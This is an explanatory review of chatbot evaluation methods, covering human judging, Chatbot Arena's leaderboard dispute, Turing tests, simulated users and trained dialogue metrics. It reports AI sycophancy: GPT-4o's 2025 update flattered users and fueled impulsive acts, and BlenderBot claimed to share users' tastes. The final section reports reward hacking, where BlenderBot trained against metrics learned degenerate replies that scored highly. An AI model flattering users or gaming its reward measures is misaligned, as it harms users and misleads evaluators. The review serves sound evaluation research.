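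Smith and colleagues assumed that the full BlenderBot was better, so they treated a larger win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method. But a method that biases judges toward long replies would also raise the win rate. When workers marked replies one at a time, they found 70% of the full BlenderBot's replies engaging, compared with 71% for the version without a minimum length. They did find the full version's longer replies interesting more often (44% compared with 35%). Showing judges the conversations side by side may therefore have exaggerated the benefit of length, including in the comparison with Meena.

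Better controls can make ratings far more repeatable. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022), each worker talked to six bots and then rated each one from 0 to 100 on seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting". One of the six was deliberately bad. It gave random replies with some words swapped for others, and the researchers discarded workers whose ratings did not clearly separate it from the rest. This removed 30% of the workers in one run and 44% in another.

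They then corrected for harsh and lenient workers by standardizing each rating:

standardized rating = (rating − worker's average rating) / worker's standard deviation

If one worker gives three bots 90, 80 and 70 and another gives them 50, 40 and 30, their standardized ratings are the same, about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. Ji and colleagues rated ten systems and then repeated the experiment, and the systems' overall scores in the two runs had a correlation of 0.969.

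This is a strong result, but the ten systems ranged from an old recurrent network to large Transformers, and a high correlation is easier to reach when systems vary widely in quality. For about 18% of the 45 pairs of systems, the difference was significant in one run but not the other. Workers were least consistent about whether a bot seemed robotic, the statement closest to the question about humanness, with a correlation of 0.65.

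### Counting specific faults

A vote shows which bot people prefer but not what is wrong with the other one. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) had evaluators label every reply yes or no for each of 16 specific behaviors, such as self-contradiction, ignoring the user or showing empathy. The evaluators first practiced on three conversations with known answers, and only those who made few mistakes on the third could continue.

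Students held 400 conversations of about 30 turns with four chatbots, one of them a version of BlenderBot 2. Evaluators then labeled specific behaviors in the conversations, scored each turn or each conversation from 1 to 5, and compared conversations side by side on eight qualities. They agreed more on most of the behavior labels than on the scores or comparisons.

Finch and colleagues compared four bots, which make six pairs. Side-by-side comparison found significant differences between at most two of the pairs on any quality, while counts of self-contradictions separated five and counts of factual errors separated all six. But they used only 32 pairs of conversations for each pair of bots, so each vote has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Marking behaviors took 15 minutes per conversation and a side-by-side comparison took 4.4, so annotators could have cast more than three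 times as many votes in the same time. The statistical test for the behavior counts also seems to treat replies in the same conversation as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. Counting behaviors is probably more sensitive than side-by-side comparison, but by less than these figures suggest.

Between 15% and 20% of the bots' replies violated common sense, so a person could expect two or three such errors in a 30-turn conversation. About 10% of the replies ignored what the user had just said. Common-sense errors were among the best predictors of students' overall ratings of a conversation, while the bots' use of factual knowledge was a poor predictor. Finch and colleagues still recommend rating overall quality from 1 to 5, because this is cheap and reliable enough, and suggest adding the behavior labels to find out where a bot goes wrong.

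### From hired judges to public voting

Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023, opened pairwise comparison to the public. A visitor to the website types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Unlike ACUTE-Eval's judges, visitors write their own questions and can vote after one answer from each model. By early 2025, researchers had access to records of two million of these comparisons.

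No visitor compares all the models, so the site needs a way to combine the votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that it uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports and online games. Each model has a rating R, and the difference between two ratings determines the probability that one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / ( 1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400) )

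A computer finds the ratings that make all the recorded votes as probable as possible. Turned around, the formula converts a win rate p into a gap in points:

gap = 400 × log₁₀( p / (1 − p) )

A win rate of 75%, like BlenderBot's against Meena, corresponds to an Elo gap of 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 191 points. A gap of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%.

The votes on BlenderBot illustrate how the rating model can predict results for pairs that have not been compared. Google employees beat crowd workers 56% to 44%, a gap of about 42 rating points. BlenderBot was about 7 points behind the employees, so it should be 35 points ahead of the crowd workers and beat them 55% of the time. The measured win rate was 56%. The same calculation predicts that BlenderBot would beat Meena 71% of the time, and the measured rate was 75%. These predictions require preferences to be transitive, meaning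 that a bot which beats B should also beat whatever B beats. They also require a chain of battles linking every chatbot to every other, and a fair sample of votes for each.

### The dispute over the leaderboard

Singh and colleagues argued that the votes were not a fair sample. They examined battles involving 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

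A rating is partly luck, so the best of many ratings is likely to be too high. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site. One scored 1052 and the other 1069. The gap is within the margin of error of about 20 points and means a win rate of only 52% for the higher-rated copy, but four other models ranked between them.

With 27 identical copies and the same margin of error, the highest-scoring one would be rated about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues estimate larger gains in simulations where the versions also differed in quality, but they give about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, so the size of the effect is unclear. If a company tests several versions and releases the one people like best, its higher rating is mostly deserved, and the part due to luck shrinks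 as votes accumulate. The rating is misleading if the public gets a different version, and Singh and colleagues note that the site did not guarantee that the public would get the version that was rated.

They also found that companies received very unequal amounts of data. Models from Google and OpenAI together took part in about 40% of battles, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together took part in about 30%. Companies that serve their own models see every prompt sent to them and can train on these prompts. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. This is good evidence that a model can get better at the Arena without getting much better in general, though it does not show that any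 particular company did this.

The operators, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that they were grateful for the feedback and planned improvements, but they also defended the platform's integrity. On its current site, Arena rejects one of the claims as unsupported by evidence and says it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. This policy explains much of the inequality but does not remove it. Showing some models more often need not bias the ratings, but it leaves the other models' ratings less certain and gives the leading companies more data.

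Singh and colleagues presented *The Leaderboard Illusion* at NeurIPS later in 2025. Some users also doubted the rankings. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, a former Tesla and OpenAI engineer, became suspicious when a Gemini model that had disappointed him ranked far ahead of everything else, while Claude 3.5, which was among the best models he used daily, ranked much lower. One person's experience is weak evidence against thousands of votes, but his complaint fits the finding that models can adapt to the Arena's voters.

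*Why machines will still not rule the world*, a paper published in October 2026, uses these findings to argue that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, not how well a model performs in long conversations where mistakes matter. It offers no new experiment on this point, and the 2025 findings are more about unfair sampling and adaptation to the test than about persuasion. Still, a visitor who votes after one answer has no more chance to notice repetition or contradiction than the judges of single replies did in 2019.

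## What the test conversations leave out

Google and Facebook did not give the people who tested Meena and BlenderBot a topic to discuss. Doğruöz and Skantze found that nearly everyone in that situation makes small talk.

### Small talk in almost every chat

Doğruöz and Skantze started from a 1996 study by Daena Goldsmith and Leslie Baxter, in which 48 university students kept a diary of their conversations for a week. Goldsmith and Baxter sorted the entries into speech events, types of conversation that people recognize by their purpose, such as gossip, making plans, breaking bad news or asking a favor. Small talk is the type that serves to pass the time and avoid being rude.

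Google published conversations with Meena and conversations between two people. Two annotators independently assigned a type to 50 of each. They agreed that 44 of the Meena chats were small talk and one was joking around, disagreed about three, and left out two for resembling a Turing test. They agreed that 49 of the 50 conversations between people were small talk.

Doğruöz and Skantze blame the test set-up for the small talk, because people talking to each other kept to it even more than Meena's partners did. Low expectations of a machine are therefore unlikely to be the main reason. In the tests, two strangers who will probably never talk again are told only to chat. The nearest everyday equivalent is a conversation at a bus stop, but people there at least share a situation they can talk about, such as a late bus.

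Small talk is also an easy test because the topic can change abruptly and a polite partner overlooks an odd remark, so a chatbot can do well without keeping track of much of the conversation. Doğruöz and Skantze suggest that developers either call their programs "small talk chatbots" or test them on a wider range of conversations.

### Sixteen kinds of conversation

They tried the second option in a pilot study with the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot. One tester held 16 chats with the bot, each meant to be a different speech event, and 16 matching chats with a person. The tester was told to keep pursuing the purpose of the chat even if the replies made no sense. The human partner, a stranger who knew nothing about speech events, was told to cooperate and to forget the earlier chats.

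Doğruöz and Skantze corrected the spelling so that typing errors would not reveal which speaker was the person, and presented both chats to judges as conversations with two chatbots. Five judges compared each pair on a seven-point scale. In the table, 3 means that all five definitely chose the person, −3 would mean that all five definitely chose BlenderBot, and 0 means no overall preference.

| Speech event | More coherent | More human | Preferred for a long chat |
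|---|---|---|---|
| Recent events | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Breaking bad news | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Conflict | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Small talk | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Decision-making | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Gossip | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Persuading | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The other nine types fell between these extremes, and BlenderBot did not come out ahead on any question for any type. Judges described its conversations as incoherent, with abrupt changes of topic. When the tester proposed deciding together how to spend $1,000, BlenderBot said it would buy a video game, suggested getting a cashier's check, and then asked whether the tester had any pets. When the tester asked it to do grocery shopping as a favor, it agreed warmly and eventually offered to take the tester to its favorite store.

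These results look very different from the near tie between BlenderBot and people that Roller and colleagues reported. Doğruöz and Skantze conclude that the bot performs worse once the conversation has a purpose. Their table only weakly supports this, because judges also clearly preferred the person in small talk, by an average of 1.8, compared with 1.9 across all 16 types of conversation. Something other than the type of conversation must explain much of the gap between the two studies.

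Several features of the study could have affected the results. The tester knew which partner was the bot and may have treated it differently. The human partner had been told to cooperate, unlike Google's volunteers. By sticking to the purpose of each chat, the tester may also have exposed faults that a more easygoing partner would have let pass. The tester held only one chat of each type with each partner, so the small-talk result could be due to chance. Doğruöz and Skantze acknowledge the problems with using one tester and call for larger studies. Their finding that the standard test consists of small talk is much better supported than their finding about how BlenderBot copes with anything else.

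### What BlenderBot's short chats hid

Roller and colleagues had warned that their chats concealed many faults, including forgetfulness. A user would mention having a dog, and BlenderBot would later ask what pets the user had. The bot could take in only 128 tokens of conversation, so in a long chat the message about the dog would drop out of its context. But Roller and colleagues say the bot can ask the question even while that message is still in its context, because it fails to infer that it already has the answer.

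In one chat from the pilot study, for example, the tester offered to teach BlenderBot to make soup and began with two cups of lentils. Three messages later, BlenderBot asked whether the tester had a favorite recipe to share. The conversation so far was about 70 words long, so it probably still fit into the context. After several more attempts, BlenderBot said that it did not want the recipe and had only been asking whether the tester had any.

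Judges who read a single conversation also miss the overuse of stock phrases. BlenderBot used "Do you have" 110 times in 100 conversations, or about once per conversation, which looks normal unless someone counts across conversations. It produced "have any hobbies" 34 times and "lot of fun" 39 times, but neither phrase appeared in an equal number of messages between people.

Roller and colleagues tried to remove this habit with unlikelihood training. During training, they counted the short phrases the model produced and compared the counts with those in people's messages. For any token that belonged to an overused phrase, they added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

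penalty = −0.25 × ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gives that token. If p is 0.1 the penalty is about 0.03, and if p is 0.9 it is about 0.58, so training pushes hardest against the phrases that the model is most certain to use. In conversations with crowd workers, this cut "Do you have" from 110 uses to 60 and "What do you" from 57 to 20.

Invented facts were a third fault. When researchers asked BlenderBot about Wojciech Zaremba, an AI researcher born in Poland, it described an Italian football player. It described Amon Tobin, a Brazilian electronic musician, as an American singer. Roller and colleagues found it easy to provoke such mistakes but seldom saw them in chats with crowd workers, which started with "Hi!" and rarely went deep. BlenderBot also tended to change the subject before its knowledge ran out. The researchers suspect that it learned this from ConvAI2, a dataset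 in which pairs of workers get to know each other.

They built a version that could look things up. One classifier decided whether a message called for outside knowledge, a search system found candidate passages in Wikipedia, and a second model chose one sentence to add to the context. This version identified Zaremba and Tobin correctly. The table compares it with the standard bot and the one trained against stock phrases, all with 2.7 billion parameters:

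| Version | Preferred to Meena | Sounded more human than Meena | Preferred to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75% | 65% | 49% |
| Trained against stock phrases | 64% | 70% | 48% |
| With Wikipedia | 61% | 59% | 47% |

Neither repair made judges more likely to choose the model as the speaker they would rather talk to. Roller and colleagues think that the chats seldom needed the extra knowledge, and that the model sometimes used it where it did not belong or got it wrong. The differences in the last column are far too small to be meaningful, and those in the first column are barely large enough to suggest that the repairs did harm. The safest reading is that judges did not notice the improvements.

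BlenderBot's habit of agreeing may even have helped it, since a person may be delighted to talk for 14 turns with someone who has identical tastes. It claimed to like the same bands as the user, both in the conversations that Roller and colleagues chose as successes and in their examples of failure. They suggest giving the bot a detailed persona and asking judges whether it kept to it, because asking judges whom they would rather talk to is unlikely to reveal that a bot is copying the user.

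### Doubling the length

Longer conversations should expose more of these faults, so Roller and colleagues collected 100 chats of 28 turns, twice the usual minimum. Judges compared the second halves of these chats with the ordinary short ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Roller and colleagues offer two explanations, that 28 turns are still too few or that judges need to evaluate the whole conversation at once. The second seems likely for repetition and contradiction, since a judge who reads only turns 15 to 28 cannot tell that the bot asked the same question in turn 3. The size of BlenderBot's context may also matter. Its messages averaged 21 tokens and its partners' 16, so 128 tokens held roughly the last seven messages. By turn 10 the bot had already lost the beginning of the chat, and at turn 20 it still had only about seven messages to work from.

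Judging whole conversations takes more work, because someone who did not take part has to read far more text. Roller and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the chats short and giving people a topic to discuss in depth. They also expected BlenderBot to become dull over days or weeks of use. It could not remember earlier conversations, which ruled out some ordinary kinds of talk. Doğruöz and Skantze left catching up with an old acquaintance out of their pilot partly for this reason.

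### Sounding human

The votes on BlenderBot also show that a chatbot can sound more human without being more engaging. The version trained to avoid stock phrases scored highest for humanness but lower than the standard bot for engagingness. Recent Turing tests show a much larger difference in models built to be useful.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used the arrangement that Alan Turing described in 1950. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 games.

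Each language model received one of two prompts. The basic prompt contained an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human, along with some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, the 1960s program, to check that interrogators could recognize a weak opponent. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator took the program for the person.

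| Program | Students | Prolific participants | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4o, which ChatGPT's users had at the time, seemed no more human than a program that rearranges sentences by fixed rules, though it was far more useful. A different prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, although its parameters, and therefore its knowledge and abilities, stayed the same.

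Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by pointing to style, such as a typing mistake. Some of their most accurate verdicts were based on a witness's ignorance, since a person is less likely than a language model to know some obscure fact. To pass, a model therefore has to hide what it knows, which is the opposite of what an assistant's users need. In UC San Diego's article about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness", whereas Turing had proposed it as a test of intelligence.

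The five-minute conversations had a median of only eight messages, fewer than the chats with Meena. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and a fixed length of 15 minutes, which raised the median to 22. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports win rates of 59% for GPT-5 and 56% for LLaMa-3.1-405B, both with the persona prompt, and 17% for ELIZA. The extra time did not help interrogators against LLaMa, which had the same overall rate as before. GPT-5's rate was lower than GPT-4.5's, but the extra time may not be the reason, because the model also changed.

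For Jones and Bergen, a program passes if interrogators do no better than chance. A small study can reach that result because it has too few games to detect a difference, so they also tested whether win rates were above 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona met this stricter standard in both groups.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) shows the problem with small studies. It describes a Turing test in Finnish, a language in which the researchers had expected imitation to be harder for a model. The judges' final verdicts were correct in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The researchers subtracted wrong verdicts from correct ones and divided by the number of games, which gives 0.03, close to the 0 expected from guessing. But with 36 games the margin of error is about 0.3 either way, so judges who were right twice as often as they were wrong could have produced the same result.

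Speech is harder to imitate than text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a Turing test on recorded spoken dialogues, in which people correctly classified 73% of all the recordings and 84% of those between a person and a machine. The judges listened to the recordings without asking questions, so the comparison with the text tests is loose. Still, a program that passes in typed small talk may not pass in other settings.

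### Pleasing the user

Developers of assistants care more about whether people like the answers than about whether the program seems human. They can measure this directly by counting users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, or by running an A/B test, which gives some users a new version and compares their behavior with that of the rest. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 on the basis of these measures and withdrew it within days.

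OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

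OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the model from flattering people, and that the clicks probably increased the flattery because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It calls this an early assessment and gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much the clicks contributed.

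Before release, the prepared evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

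A click records what a user thinks of one answer when they read it. Someone who has just described a quarrel may be pleased to hear that they were entirely right, and any harm would come later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, it also promised to test for flattery and to block a release if testers' impressions were bad, even when the metrics were good.

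BlenderBot had the same weakness on a small scale when it claimed to share its users' tastes. The consequences were minor because people chatted with it about hobbies for a few minutes. OpenAI acknowledged that by 2025 many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that it had not made this use a priority when testing the model. Such advice needs a separate test of whether it is true or wise, because a user's satisfaction is not evidence of either.

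### Simulated users and chosen situations

Testing longer conversations with people is expensive, so researchers have begun to replace the person with a second language model. This works only if the model behaves like a user. *DialogueForge* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how convincingly different models could do so. Each test began with the opening question from a real conversation with a chatbot. One model then continued as the user while GPT-4o mini replied as the chatbot, and the conversation stopped after 6 or 12 turns. GPT-4o then judged whether an AI had written the user's messages.

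Every model passed less often at 12 turns than at 6. On conversations that began with questions from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chats, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 73% to 27%. A version fine-tuned on real conversations fell less, from 78% to 61%. GPT-4o, which passed more than 90% of the time at 6 turns, lost only 6 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to models losing track of the conversation and becoming more generic. Some decline would occur anyway, because a longer conversation gives the judge more chances to notice something. If each half of a 12-turn conversation passed independently at the 6-turn rate, the chance that both passed would be the square of that rate. This predicts a 53% pass rate for Llama-3.1-8B, but the actual rate was 27%, so its messages probably did deteriorate. For GPT-4o it predicts a loss of up to 9 points, so the actual loss of 6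 points is not evidence of deterioration.

When the judge saw a simulated conversation beside a real one, length made much less difference. Llama-3.1-8B went undetected in only 21% of cases at 6 turns and 26% at 12. Zhu and colleagues think the comparison makes simulated users so easy to spot that additional turns add little. Passing when judged alone is therefore weak evidence that a model resembles a user. The judge was also a language model, which may notice different things from a person. Simulated conversations tended to run longer than real ones, and many reached the limit before completing the task.

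These results matter for any test that relies on a simulated user. If the simulated user becomes vague or forgets its goal after several turns, a chatbot's apparent decline in a long conversation could partly come from the simulated user. Using a stronger model or fine-tuning on real messages reduces the problem, but Naous and colleagues found that it can also make the test harder for the assistant.

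Researchers can decide what a simulated user does, which is a clear advantage. Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues (2026) used this control to test math tutors in *SIT-Eval*. They wrote 12 rules for what a good tutor should do in particular situations. For example, a tutor should not solve the problem when the student says "Can you just tell me the answer?" They also listed nine actions a student might take, such as asking for the answer outright or getting distracted. At every turn, a language model playing the student took one of these actions, chosen at random with equal probability. Another model then checked the tutor's reply against each rule that applied.

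This addresses the problem that Doğruöz and Skantze identified, but only one turn at a time. Some situations are too rare in natural conversations to test, though a tutor with millions of students will meet them every day. Mussabayev and colleagues tested eight language models and found that models with similar overall scores broke quite different rules. All were weakest at asking students to clarify ambiguous remarks and guiding them with questions.

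On a set of prepared dialogues, the judge's labels matched the known correct ones 84.4% of the time, and the judge was more often too strict than too lenient. Individual scores are therefore rough, especially for the rule about adapting explanations to the student, where the judge was right only 72% of the time.

Equal sampling also changes what an overall score means. Suppose a tutor handles eight of the nine actions well 95% of the time but the ninth only 20% of the time. With equal sampling it scores 87%. If real students take the ninth action in 1% of their messages and the tutor's success rates stay the same, it would do well in 94% of real exchanges. The 87% score is better for finding the fault. The 94% figure is better for predicting how often an ordinary student will meet it, but calculating that figure requires data on how often each situation really occurs.

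## Automatic judges: trained metrics and large language models

Metrics that compare a reply with a reference give low scores to good replies that differ from it. Many researchers have therefore followed Liu and colleagues' suggestion and trained models to score replies. Most of the newer models need no reference and instead estimate how well a reply fits the conversation so far. More recently, researchers have simply prompted a large language model to judge replies.

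### Learning from ratings, random replies and reactions

ADEM, which several members of Liu's team published in 2017, learns from human ratings. A recurrent network converts the context, a reference reply and the reply being scored into lists of numbers, and a formula with trainable weights computes a score from them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared difference between ADEM's scores and people's ratings. For example, if people rated two replies 4 and 2 and ADEM predicts 3.5 and 3, the squared differences are 0.25 and 1, and their average is 0.625.

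ADEM still needs references. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* that each new kind of conversation requires new references and ratings, both of which are expensive. They also describe a 2019 test by other researchers in which deleting the punctuation from replies raised ADEM's score in 64% of cases.

RUBER, from 2018, dispenses with the ratings. One half of it compares the reply with a reference by means of word embeddings. The other half takes only the user's message and the reply. Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Engagement*, explain how this half learns. A program pairs a message once with the reply that really followed it and once with a random reply from another conversation, and trains a network to give the real pair the higher score. The quantity that training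 reduces has this form:

penalty = max( 0, m − s(real) + s(random) )

Here s is the network's score and m is a margin that the developers choose. If m is 0.5 and the network gives the real reply 0.7 and the random one 0.4, the penalty is 0.2. The penalty falls to zero once the real reply scores 0.5 higher than the random one. Training needs no human ratings, because the random pairs serve as the bad examples. Ghazarian had earlier found that the reference-free half agreed with people better alone than combined with the other half.

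Random replies are easy to reject, though, because they are usually about something else, so the network can do well by checking little more than the topic. The training data for DEB, a later metric, also included irrelevant replies designed to be deceptive. In *MME-CRS*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) drew ten random replies each time, sorted them by similarity to the real one and used the middle one.

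A reply can fit the conversation and still be dull, so Ghazarian and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize engaging replies. They had ratings only for whole conversations, and gave each reply the rating of its conversation. On a sample of 297 replies, these ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with crowd workers' ratings of the individual replies, which made them usable but noisy.

USR (2020) combines several of these signals. One model measures fluency by hiding words of the reply and computing the probability it gives them. A second does RUBER's task of telling real replies from random ones, and a third checks whether the reply uses the facts the speaker was supposed to draw on.

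FED, which Shikib Mehri and Maxine Eskenazi also published in 2020, needs neither ratings nor any training of its own. It uses DialoGPT as the judge. After a baffling reply, people are more likely to write "That makes no sense!" than after a clear one, and DialoGPT has learned from 147 million dialogues what people tend to write next. For each quality they wanted to measure, Mehri and Eskenazi wrote some positive follow-up remarks, p₁, p₂ and so on, and some negative ones, n₁, n₂ and so on. For a context c and a reply r,

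FED(c, r) = [ ln P(p₁ | c, r) + ln P(p₂ | c, r) + … ] − [ ln P(n₁ | c, r) + ln P(n₂ | c, r) + … ]

where P is the probability that DialoGPT gives to the remark as the next turn.

In this example with invented probabilities, a user says "I just got back from Norway." One chatbot asks whether they saw the fjords, and another replies that its car is blue. The score uses one positive remark, "That makes sense!", and one negative remark, "That makes no sense!" After the question about fjords, DialoGPT gives the positive remark a probability of 0.0004 and the negative one 0.0001, so the score is ln(0.0004) − ln(0.0001), or 1.39. After the reply about the car, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0010, and the score is −1.61.

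Long remarks are less probable than short ones, whatever reply they follow. But FED uses the same remarks for every reply, so their length shifts all the scores by about the same amount and hardly affects their order. Mehri and Eskenazi used FED to score 18 qualities, eight for single replies and ten for whole conversations.

### Twenty-three metrics on ten datasets

Developers had mostly tested these metrics on different data, so nobody could tell which was best. In *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) ran 23 metrics on ten collections of replies and conversations that people had rated. Eskenazi and Mehri had designed USR and FED. The table gives Spearman correlations with the ratings for nine of the metrics. The first four columns of figures are for single replies and the last two are for whole conversations, which had no references.

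| Metric | Talk about facts (TopicalChat) | Persona chat (ConvAI2) | Everyday talk (DailyDialog) | Twitter (DSTC6) | Chats from the Meena study | Chats with newer bots (DSTC9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.32 | – | – |
| ADEM | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 | – | – |
| RUBER | 0.26 | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.09 | – | – |
| USR | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
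| USL-H | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| GRADE | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| DEB | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| DynaEval | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| FED | −0.14 | −0.07 | 0.06 | −0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

Most of the figures between −0.1 and 0.1 are not statistically significant. USL-H resembles USR but also checks whether replies are grammatical. GRADE tracks how topics connect from turn to turn, and DynaEval learned to tell well-formed conversations from altered ones.

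Yeh and colleagues conclude that USR, GRADE, DEB and USL-H are the best metrics for single replies. For whole conversations they name DynaEval, FED, Ghazarian's engagement classifier and FlowScore, which models how information builds up over a dialogue. No metric was best on every dataset. FED was second only to DynaEval on the Meena chats, but its correlation with human ratings was slightly negative on single replies about facts. One reason is that Yeh and colleagues averaged FED's scores for separate qualities into one, which it was not designed for.

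Most metrics did best on the data their developers had used. GRADE ranked first on ConvAI2, a test set its own team had built. USR was trained on TopicalChat and was the best single metric there. ADEM was trained on Twitter and Ubuntu conversations, and its only significant correlation in the table is on Twitter.

Results also depended on which systems had written the replies. USR's correlation with the ratings was 0.64 on one test set based on DailyDialog, where the replies came from people and an older recurrent network, but only 0.06 on another, where they came from two Transformer systems. Telling a person from a weak network is much easier than telling two decent chatbots apart. For the same reason, word-overlap metrics did quite well on the Twitter data, where all the systems were simple. METEOR scored 0.32 there, higher than any trained metric in the table. Weak systems often produce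 words unrelated to the conversation, and a comparison with a reference can detect that.

USR's correlation was 0.42 on replies retrieved from a store of old messages and 0.15 on newly generated ones. The lower figure is the relevant one because nearly all current chatbots generate their replies. GRADE dropped less, from 0.43 to 0.31, and FlowScore did better on generated replies.

Half of the reference-free metrics got worse as conversations grew longer. Contexts averaged 23 words in ConvAI2, 87 in the Meena study and 232 in DSTC9. Many of the metrics build on BERT, a language model that Google trained on books and Wikipedia to fill in missing words. FED and two others use GPT-2-style models, and their correlations rose with length. Yeh and colleagues suggest that BERT's training favors local coherence and that its limited context length also hurts performance.

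Automatic metrics agree with ratings much better when they rank chatbots instead of replies. On the DSTC9 data, FlowScore's correlation with ratings was only 0.14 for single conversations, but 0.90 for the average scores of 20 chatbots. Averaging again cancels out much of the random error, but the correlation is only meaningful with enough chatbots. GRADE's DailyDialog set had only two, so the correlation could only be 1, as it was for BLEU-4, or −1, as it was for METEOR.

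Combining metrics helped, and a plain average of everything Yeh and colleagues tested reached 0.47 on TopicalChat, more than any single metric. In a later contest, teams submitted metrics for five collections of rated replies they had not seen. Zhang and colleagues won with MME-CRS, a weighted mixture of five kinds of metric, which had an average correlation of 0.31, against 0.18 for the organizers' baseline. Without the two parts that check whether a reply fits the context and its topic, the winner's correlation would have been 0.11, so these metrics mostly detect whether a reply is on topic.

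### Training BlenderBot to please the metrics

To see what happens when a chatbot is trained for a high score, Deriu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise BlenderBot's score on one metric at a time. The six metrics were USR, its fluency and relevance parts separately, MAUDE (trained to distinguish real replies from random ones), ATT (trained to distinguish people's replies from machines') and the probability that BlenderBot's own language model assigned to a reply. With three collections of conversations, this made 18 experiments. They ran each one ten times and kept the run with the highest score.

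In 13 of the 18 experiments, BlenderBot gave essentially the same reply to everything. To score well on MAUDE in everyday conversations, it said it hoped things would work out and asked, "What kind of car did you get?" This scored 0.99 out of 1 in reply to someone who had been talking about a business meeting. To score well on ATT, it produced strings of exclamation marks, asterisks and swear words. In three experiments it repeated the user's words, sometimes with "you" changed to "I". In the remaining two it filled in a template. When a user said that being well prepared for a presentation had given them confidence, it denied having gained confidence that way, said it was sorry to hear that, and asked what they meant.

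The table shows average scores on DailyDialog. The last column is for a program that simply copies the context.

| Metric | BlenderBot before | People | BlenderBot's learned trick | Plain copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, all parts | 4.95 | 7.90 | 7.09 | 9.43 |
| USR, relevance | 0.44 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| USR, fluency | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| MAUDE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| ATT | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.44 | 0.0002 |
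| BlenderBot's language model | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

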